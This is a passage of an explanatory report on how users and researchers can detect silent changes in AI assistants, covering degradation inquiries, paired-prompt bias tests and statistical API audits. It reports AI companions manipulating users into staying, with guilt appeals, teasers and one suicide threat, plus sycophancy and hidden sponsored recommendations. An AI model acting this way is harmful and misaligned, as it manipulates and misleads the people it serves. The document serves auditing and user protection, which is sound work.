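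The best test of the sceptics' view is an inquiry into OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. Complaints grew after OpenAI released a new Codex model on 15 September 2025, although staff saw nothing wrong in their own use or in the main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the findings of a team that investigated full-time for a week. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 experimental switches from the software, and went through over 100 user reports a day.

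The team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug had made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also got less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to free up space, and more sessions were being summarised this way.

Customers were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, although their sessions had not become noticeably longer. The team's tests favoured simpler setups, so some of what felt like a worse model may have come from how people used the assistant. Users also said Codex had become slower, but response times had improved overall. The model did sometimes waste time by retrying tasks with longer and longer waits.

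In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user who publishes as johnzfitch, reported a fault that had been in Codex since a release on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published the findings of its inquiry. According to that account, security code that ran whenever the program started caused the fault, and a fix followed within a day. The fault can't explain the complaints from September, but it shows that a company can investigate intensively for a week and still miss a real problem.

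| Complaints | What investigators found | Evidence of deliberate cost-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mid-2023 | Changed behaviour, with no clear loss of ability | None |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three server bugs | None |
| Codex, September–October 2025 | Several small faults and more complicated setups | None |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A lower default, a bug and a harmful instruction | Weak, and only for the default |

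In all four cases something had changed, as it had when users objected to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. But these are only the complaints that grew loud enough for someone to investigate. Providers receive complaints all the time, and Anthropic at first couldn't tell those of March 2026 from the usual ones. The share of complaints that prove unfounded is unknown, because nobody publishes postmortems of those. A large and sudden wave of complaints from experienced users is probably good evidence that something has changed, but poor evidence of the cause, since the popular theory of secret rationing has not been confirmed in any of the four cases.

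### Who was in a position to notice

The people who caught these declines were unusually well placed to do so, because they used the assistant for hours a day, their code failed when the assistant was wrong, and some had months of logs to compare. In the earlier example, cutting quality stopped being profitable once 1.8% of users a month noticed and left. More than 1.8% of professional programmers very likely notice a change as large as Claude Code's, but it is less clear how many leave. Some told reporters that they had cancelled, but Anthropic has not published how many did.

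Even programmers may miss a decline in quality if they aren't watching the assistant work. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working alongside the assistant, but may stay hidden in an automated process until "3 tasks downstream". People increasingly use coding assistants in automated processes.

Changes in how an assistant treats people are even harder to notice through use alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the same test on ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Hardly any users repeat a test in this way.

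Someone who asks an assistant which pension fund to choose has no failing code to reveal a bad answer and usually no second answer to compare it with. If the advice became slightly worse for seven weeks, as Claude Code did, users would probably not complain, and engineers who rely on complaints would have no reason to investigate.

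## Signals that users and interfaces can provide

People who can't judge an assistant's advice by its results can still test the assistant by checking whether its answers change when they should stay the same. Most of these tests need only an ordinary account and a record of earlier answers.

### The paired-prompt test

A paired prompt is one question asked twice with a single detail changed. To look for commercial bias, the tester changes whether a sponsor or the provider's owner stands to gain from the answer. Users can do this by changing the names in the question, even though they can't edit the hidden system prompt.

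The counts in this example are invented. Suppose a provider has started to earn commission from a hotel chain called Northstar. A tester writes 200 questions, each giving the price, location and reviews of two hotels, and makes two versions of each question. In one version the first hotel is a Northstar, and in the other it belongs to a similar chain that pays no commission. The tester enters each version in a new conversation with memory switched off and records whether the assistant recommends the first hotel.

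| | Recommended under the other name | Not recommended under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended as a Northstar** | 70 | 38 |
| **Not recommended as a Northstar** | 14 | 78 |

The assistant recommended the hotel 108 times (54%) as a Northstar and 84 times (42%) under the other name. The answer changed in 52 pairs, with 38 favoring the Northstar name and 14 favoring the other. If the name had no effect, some answers would still change because assistants vary from one attempt to the next, but about as often in each direction. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.12% of the time, so the name almost certainly affects the recommendation.

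That isn't yet evidence of objective drift, because the model may always have preferred Northstar, perhaps after training on flattering reviews. The tester needs results from before the commission began. Suppose the changed answers in that earlier round split 27 to 23, so that the assistant favoured Northstar by two percentage points instead of 12. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two rounds about one time in 20. The evidence that the assistant has changed is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it has a preference. Most users won't have an earlier round to compare, so it is best to save a set of test questions while the assistant still seems fine.

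Small biases are very hard to find this way. With the same amount of random variation, about 140 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point bias at the usual 5% threshold, while a one-point bias requires about 20,000. Testing many names can also produce false positives, since about two out of 40 hotel chains would cross that threshold by chance even if the assistant had no bias toward any of them.

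Researchers who write the system prompt can keep a model's existing preferences from being mistaken for commercial bias. Wu and colleagues did this by choosing the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial. Outsiders testing a real service can't choose the sponsors, so they have to compare its answers on different dates, or compare an account that carries ads with one that doesn't.

The questions should also come from different kinds of users. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people who seemed well off and 49% of the time to people who seemed poor, so a tester who always poses as the same kind of user could misjudge the bias.

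Scoring can go wrong too. *Just Ask for a Table* used one language model to grade another's answers and at first found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of trials, although earlier results implied about 65%. The grading model had used its whole word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. In another error, the grader counted the word "sponsoring" in the tested model's private reasoning as disclosure to the user, which produced a hidden sponsorship rate of 3% instead of about 96%. Testers should keep every answer so that someone else can check the count.

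After they fixed these faults, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight only 45% of the time, compared with the expected rate of about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model it offers as GPT-4o. That is plausible, but they also ran far fewer trials per condition than Wu and colleagues and mixed the conditions differently, which could also explain the gap.

### Flattery, sources and effort

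A similar test can detect drift towards approval, the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update. The user asks a question neutrally, then again after stating an opinion, and again after stating the opposite opinion. If the assistant's verdict changes to match each opinion, it is just agreeing with the user. Some change is reasonable, because an opinion can reveal relevant facts. For example, someone who prefers a fixed-rate mortgage may be unable to afford an unexpected rise in payments. Users can avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers or by describing a dispute from each side in turn, since an assistant shouldn't tell both flatmates that the other one is in the wrong. The test has to be repeated over time to show whether sycophancy has grown, because a single round only measures its current level.

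Users can also record which brands an assistant recommends and which websites it cites. A shift may mean that the provider has changed the assistant's objective, but it could also come from changes in prices, stock or the web. Users can hold these constant by pasting the same fact sheet into every question. If the recommendations still shift, the cause is probably the model or its instructions. If they shift only when the assistant looks up information itself, the cause is more likely to be its retrieval system or the pages it finds, some of which sponsors may have paid for.

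An assistant may also do less work before it acts. Programmers can count file reads per edit or how often they interrupt the assistant, as Vanik did, and people who use an assistant for research can count the searches it runs and the sources it opens. A drop in this work is a sign of quality degradation, whether accidental or to save money. It is poor evidence about whose interests the assistant serves, because an assistant can also do a lot of work on a sponsor's behalf.

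### Pressure to stay

An assistant that serves its user should let them leave, so its replies to goodbyes are a good place to look for signs that its objective is time spent. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined such replies in six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

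| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app, and the share across all 1,200 replies was 31%.

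To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four replies that were more forceful, including "I exist solely for you", kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

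Curiosity drove the response to the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In about three-quarters of 250 reviewed conversations where people had replied at least once, they repeated that they wanted to go. In a later experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

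A provider that uses crude pressure therefore risks its reputation, but the mildest tactic, the "one more thing" message, was also the most effective. Only 4% of the people who continued after that message reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those who continued after the companion pretended to grab their arm.

The app results come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether the companions' behavior had changed. They also don't show that the companies ordered that behavior. Users write popular characters on several of the apps, and a model trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy replies without any instruction. Flourish does show that companions don't have to behave this way.

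Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in long relationships. They interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, and most shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that ended every turn with another question. One companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave, although another user had based that character on a mentally ill person in a novel. Some participants used general assistants as companions. When one participant told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether". The study can't show how common any of this is because it interviewed only 16 volunteers.

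Milder hooks have appeared in ordinary use of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not say what caused this phrasing, which could equally have come from training on users' approval or from a wish to lengthen conversations.

Anyone can repeat the farewell test by sending the same goodbyes in new conversations every few months and counting the replies that contain a question, a teaser or an appeal to feelings. The test needs no expert knowledge, because the user knows that they wanted to leave.

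### What ChatGPT and other assistants disclose

Users would have less to work out if the interface showed them what had changed. OpenAI documents ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, in some detail.

| Disclosure | What ChatGPT users get | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version labels | A menu with names such as GPT-6.2, and general labels such as "Latest" and "Instant" | Which model a general label stands for today |
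| Dated change notes | Separate logs for the product and its models | How much behaviour changed, beyond phrases such as "more natural" |
| Effort settings | Levels from Instant to Extra High, depending on the plan | How much work each level buys |
| Visible reasoning | A trace of the model's thinking on some answers | Whether an answer without a trace involved any |
| System prompt | Notes on some changes to it | The wording |
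| Live experiments | A general statement that they take place | Whether this user is in one |
| Confidence | Doubt expressed in words | How often answers worded that way are right |

Labels can mislead even careful readers. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model behind the Think option on the Free and Go plans, whereas the October release notes listed GPT-6 Luna for those plans. Both may be correct, but a user who presses Think for a harder question is unlikely to expect an older generation of model.

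A provider can reduce the effort behind a setting without changing the setting's name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on the Standard and Light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened Extended by mistake. For 25 days, people who had chosen more thinking got less of it under the same label. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and described the changes in an entry dated that day. It says it adjusts these defaults through "ongoing experiments".

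Visible reasoning traces are also an incomplete signal. When GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might show no trace if Instant passed a question to the Thinking model and the reasoning was brief. A missing trace was therefore weak evidence that the model had not reasoned about the question.

Other providers disclose different things. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI later promised to do the same for Grok. Claude Code has an effort selector but hides Claude's reasoning by default. In 2025, Google's Gemini app had a model menu, a dated list of updates and an option to view the model's thinking. None of these four assistants has routinely shown a tested confidence percentage beside each answer.

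OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In September 2025 it added a section called "No other objectives". The spec gives testers a public standard to hold the company to, though it can't prove that ChatGPT complies.

### Whether cues improve reliance

Disclosures help only if people respond to them. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested assistants that step in when a user's trust gets too high or too low. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors making diagnoses.

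When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower, even though they had already committed to their own answer. Psychologists call committing first "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they see the advice, but it evidently doesn't protect them completely.

In one version, whenever trust rose above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. On problems where the person and the AI had initially disagreed, overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8% to 20%. Showing such reasons every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, doing so left highly trusting users worse off than showing none.

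A forced ten-second pause before the final choice also reduced overreliance. For the user in the earlier example of when checking is worthwhile, each pause costs about six cents. At the original error rate of 0.2%, the pause is worth it only if it prevents more than half of all errors, but at 5% it needs to prevent only about one in 45. The pause is most useful when the error rate has risen without the user knowing.

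The results held up in a smaller test with a real language model. Among highly trusting users, the share of wrong answers they switched to fell from 56% to 42%. But Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer after every problem, which few assistants can do, and asked them each time how much they trusted the AI. Their best method for estimating trust from behaviour alone had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. The high-trust moments in each group also came from different people, so part of the difference between 56% and 42% may reflect who came to trust the AI.

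People also dislike cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making users answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a provider that competes on user satisfaction has little reason to adopt them.

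An AI can also help by admitting doubt in words. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), people answering medical questions agreed with an AI less often, and were right more often, when its answers began with "I'm not sure, but…". *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) points out that Kim's participants still did worse overall than people who had no AI.

Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which websites they visited. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots, and little on the answer itself. A friendly tone made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

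People who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. Those who consulted a second AI may simply have been more skilled. Even so, an assistant from another company is an appealing check because the first provider doesn't control it.

Even a perfect display of the assistant's confidence would not address objective drift. For example, an assistant can accurately report 95% confidence that a hotel suits the user and still have picked it for the commission.

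### When the provider controls the cue

Users would need protection from the same company that supplies nearly every interface cue, and which can choose cues that keep trust high regardless of how the assistant has changed.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, an assistant offered arguments for its answer when users' trust was low, and people rejected 13% to 31% fewer correct answers. This helps users whose distrust is mistaken, but a provider whose assistant had got worse could use the same method to talk users out of justified suspicion. The researchers also tried showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" when it was doing no extra thinking. The message did little to change people's decisions, but nothing on the screen would have revealed that it was false. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people.

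Measures of complacency can help providers protect users or exploit them. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that companies track how often users override an AI and how quickly they accept its output. If people accept its doubtful answers as readily as its confident ones, they have probably stopped evaluating them. The article offers no data, but the reasoning is sound. A well-meaning provider could use these measures to decide when to slow users down, while an exploitative one could use them to identify the users least likely to notice a switch to a cheaper model or a sponsored recommendation.

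Some cues are still useful despite this objection. A dated note that names the model and the change makes a claim that people can check, unlike a friendly tone or a "thinking" animation. If the note is false, a regulator could treat it as deception. Checkable cues protect users better when outsiders compare them with what the assistant does.

| Signal | What it detects | Who can see it | How it fails |
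|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Favour towards a named company | Anyone with an account and time | Misses small biases, and can't show that money was the cause |
| Answers that follow the user's opinion | Drift towards approval | Any user | Some changes are reasonable, and providers can train for known tests |
| Shifts in products or sources | A change in objective or retrieval | Users who keep records | Prices, stock and the web also change |
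| Less work before acting | Quality degradation, including cost-cutting | Users who can see the steps | A better model may need fewer steps |
| Pressure at goodbye | An objective of time spent | Any user | The character may be written that way, and mild hooks seem harmless |
| Model and version labels | Replacement of a model | Users who look | Behaviour can change under the same name |
| Dated change notes | Changes the provider knows about and reports | Anyone who reads them | They can be late or vague, and omit undiscovered bugs |
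| Effort settings | A lower default | Users whose plan includes them | The work behind a level can shrink |
| Visible reasoning | Skipped steps | Users of products that show it | The provider can hide or shorten it |
| Published system prompts | Edits to standing instructions | Anyone | They don't reveal changes in training or retrieval |
| Notice of live experiments | Temporary differences between users | Users, if the provider tells them | General notices don't identify who is affected |
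| Confidence displays | Answers that need checking | Any user, where offered | They can be overconfident, and don't reveal whom the advice serves |

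## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Anyone can ask a model the same questions in March and April and compare the answers. But a language model generates its words partly at random, so its answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether answers differ by more than this ordinary variation. Most of these tests use an API, an access point (or endpoint) through which developers' programs send questions to a model.

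### False alarms and misses

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) states it as P = Q, where P is the probability of each possible answer from a reference and Q is the probability of each possible answer from the service under test. The reference can be a set of earlier answers from the same service, to test whether the service has changed, or a trusted copy of an open-weight model, to test whether a company is serving the model it advertises.

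The tester measures how far the two sets of answers differ, then works out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the tester usually rejects the null hypothesis. A false alarm means flagging a service that hasn't changed. A test's power is its chance of catching a real change, so a test with 80% power misses one real change in five.

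A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test but not for constant monitoring, because hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services hourly and found only 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so with a 5% threshold nearly every alarm would have been false. They instead flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

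A stricter threshold also delays the detection of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, handle this trade-off by adding up evidence from repeated comparisons with a fixed baseline. In their trials, replacing or quantizing a model set off an alarm at the next check. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, took 18 checks to detect.

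### How many tasks a benchmark needs

The most familiar test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. To detect a fall in accuracy from *p* to *q* with 80% power at the 5% level, a tester needs roughly

**tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A fall from 80% to 77% is about the size of the 3% drop Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code. Detecting it takes 7.84 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many.

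Testers may need fewer tasks if they use the same ones both times. Suppose 6.5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 3.5% go from wrong to right. The net fall is still three points, but about 870 tasks are enough to detect it, because the tester can ignore tasks whose result stayed the same. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

Cost pushes testers toward much smaller benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily set of 105 everyday tests that costs less than $50 to run. By the formula above, comparing two such runs would reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it were at least about 17 points, though repeating the tests every day makes smaller falls detectable.

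In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, GardenBench's results suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days. OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July, so the benchmark may have detected a real change. But in August the three best models often changed order from day to day, so a dip lasting a few days could also be chance.

Benchmarks also miss changes that don't affect whether answers are correct, such as a new preference for a sponsor's hotel.

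### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' test can pick up any difference in wording, including between answers that are equally good. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, A and B. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

**difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B**

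Suppose answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, while answers from different sets match at 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference of 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

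With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-written). When a model had received a little extra training on code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Testers may therefore be able to detect retraining without guessing its subject.

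The Rank-based Uniformity Test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare that answer with 100 answers from a copy of the model on their own computer. They score each answer by how unexpected its tokens are under that copy, then find where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If both models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are.

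The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test and route its prompts to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that altered only some answers, and averaged the test's power over every share from none to all. The average was at least 86% for models with a hidden prompt telling them to ignore safety rules, 39% to 64% for models quantized to 4 bits per weight, and only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. A company could therefore save some money with 8-bit quantization and probably escape this test, though such mild quantization may also do users little harm.

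### Watching a single token

Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log-probabilities. After repeating this, they average the log-probability of each token and compare the averages between two periods:

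**difference = average, over all tokens, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|**

They then shuffle the samples, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to see whether chance could explain the result. They tried the method on hundreds of slightly altered copies of five open-weight models. The difference it measured was larger for an altered copy than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 88% for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. The method could detect a single step of extra training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for the algebra questions.

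The main drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Much the same group of researchers then designed a method called B3IT that needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. If *gap* is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two tokens and *T* is the temperature, the chance of getting the first one is

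**1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))**

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, a difference that would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.9%. A prompt that used to give two different replies can therefore start giving only one after a change too small to matter to a user.

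B3IT finds such prompts by sending short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. It records 50 replies to each of five prompts, then sends each prompt three times at every later check. If a prompt's two possible replies are still equally likely, all three replies will match by chance one time in four, so relying on a single prompt would cause many false alarms. All five prompts would each get three matching replies in the same check only about one time in 1,000.

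In laboratory trials, B3IT distinguished altered models from unaltered ones almost as well as log-probability tracking did, at a cost of about $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method did little better than guessing at the same cost. The high sensitivity of B3IT and log-probability tracking is also a weakness, because neither can show whether a change is large enough to matter to users.

### A minority of substituted answers

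A provider could send only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. This is hard to catch because even honest providers use different temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties for the same model. A test that accepts only one setup will raise false alarms, but allowing for all of them may make it miss the substitution.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, released in October, try to separate the two. They measure how surprising each answer is to the advertised model, running on their own computer:

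**score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation**

An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. Another model's answers tend to stay surprising even after this adjustment. The test then counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest setups would produce, typically five to eight in 200. If 20 of the 200 answers came from a substitute model and half of those scored above 3, the count would be about ten, enough for an alarm.

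The test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When Mei and colleagues mixed in 10% of answers from another model, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test caught none of the main substitutions, although Mei and colleagues were evaluating their own test and may not have got the best performance from the others. They made these mixtures in the laboratory and did not catch a company doing this.

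API-TAIL almost always missed the switch when the advertised model was replaced by its cheaper previous release, served by the same developer and giving long answers. Its power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests. Quietly sending some users to the older model would be an obvious way for a developer to save money, and it might be the hardest substitution to detect.

| Method | Cost | Can it test a model whose weights are secret? | Main weakness |
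|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Under $1 per audit | Yes, against its own earlier answers | Harmless formatting changes can set it off |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | 100 requests, plus local computing | No | Misses mild quantization |
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year, hourly | Only if the API returns log-probabilities | Most APIs don't return them |
| B3IT | About $2.20 a year, hourly | Yes, if near-ties exist and the first token is visible | Some models hide their reasoning, and with it the first token |
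| API-TAIL | Under $0.16 per audit, plus local computing | No | Misses closely related models |

### What monitoring of live services has found

Undisclosed differences are common among companies that host open-weight models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta published. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers, and one of those two, Together AI, passed every test. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI but did this work at Stanford, and the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

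A model's answers can change without getting worse. In Gao and colleagues' tests on programming tasks, the size of the statistical difference between answers explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

B3IT monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a small Mistral model had started going to a newer, larger one. That is the strongest check on any of these live results, because the researchers could not verify most of the others.

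In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared several companies serving the same model, Kimi K2. They detected no change in the version served by Moonshot, which developed the model, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's version flagged a change. A company that spreads requests across different kinds of hardware could produce this pattern without changing the model.

Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, which they observed for a combined total of about seven years. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps the versions it sells to developers stable, but the study doesn't cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI often changes models and settings.

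Unofficial resellers provide the best evidence of customers paying for one model and getting another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell cheap access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch doesn't prove what the seller intended. These resellers have far less reputation to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how those companies act.

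### What an alarm can't tell users

Many alarms have innocent causes. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Gao and colleagues' method flagged one service every time because its answers lacked a leading space. In 79% to 99% of audits, API-TAIL flagged a company that openly adds its own system prompt. A provider that fixes a security flaw or improves its model should also set off an alarm.

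Identifying what changed in a model is harder than detecting a change. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee could usually tell whether a service ran a descendant of a known model, but not which descendant.

A test that detects no change doesn't prove that the model has stayed the same, either. Chauvin and colleagues compare each day's responses with those of the day before, so if a provider moved users to a new model over several weeks, the daily difference might never cross the threshold. Leshin and colleagues compare responses with a fixed baseline, which is better suited to slow changes. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and always answer them with the old model, which would be easiest if the prompt were unusual, such as a lone "x".

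The largest gap is between the API and the app that most people use. ChatGPT's answers depend on hidden instructions, the user's memories, live experiments and searches, so two people can get different answers on the same day from the same model. A tester can reduce these differences by using several new accounts with memory turned off, but the chat window doesn't show log-probabilities or let the tester set the temperature. Tests of the API also miss changes made only in the app, such as Claude Code's faults in 2026 or an instruction in the app's system prompt to favour a sponsor.

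Even a perfect test of the app would not show whose interests a change served. But when a test detects a change, testers have a date for it, so they can repeat paired prompts and compare the results with those from before the change.

### Pinned versions, auditors and attestation

A pinned version is a dated copy of a model that the provider promises not to change, so customers can keep using the model they tested until they choose to move. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine model developers. All nine offered versioned names through their APIs, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name stood for. One general name, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", covered ten releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version its chatbot used.

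Letting users pin a model version in consumer apps would remove much of a provider's power to change an assistant without their consent, but it would also leave some people on models with known faults. If users could have pinned OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, some would probably have kept it because they liked it. A reasonable compromise would be to let users stay on an old version for a few months, with exceptions for urgent safety fixes. Pinning would have to cover the system prompt and reasoning effort as well as the weights, or the provider could still change how the model behaved.

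Customers also have to trust that a version's name is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders verify that the model answering them was the one described in its safety tests. The hosting company Replicate comes closer by naming each version with a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents that changes if they do. Customers can use the hash to request that exact version later, but they still have to trust Replicate to run it.

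Outside testing also faces legal obstacles. Six of the nine developers had terms that either banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses in language that might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testers who work in good faith for research or the public interest. They would also require providers to log changes to system prompts, routing, search tools and computing budgets within a fixed time. Testers would at least know from the log when to test, and a provider that left out a commission instruction would be breaking a clear rule.

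Auditors with inside access could find out why an assistant had changed. They could examine the model's weights and training data, as the successful teams did in the hidden-objective experiment. At a real provider they could also examine the system prompt, the reward signals used in training, commission contracts and staff messages about the change. They would have to be independent of the provider. They would also need to return without warning, because the provider could edit the system prompt after a clean report.

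Hardware attestation could let users check the model between an auditor's visits. A protected area of a chip calculates a hash of the software and model it has loaded, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the auditor approved. The provider can keep the weights secret, since the hash doesn't reveal them. But attestation covers only what the chip hashes. If it hashes only the weights, a provider could add an instruction to the system prompt to favor a sponsor, and the check would still pass.

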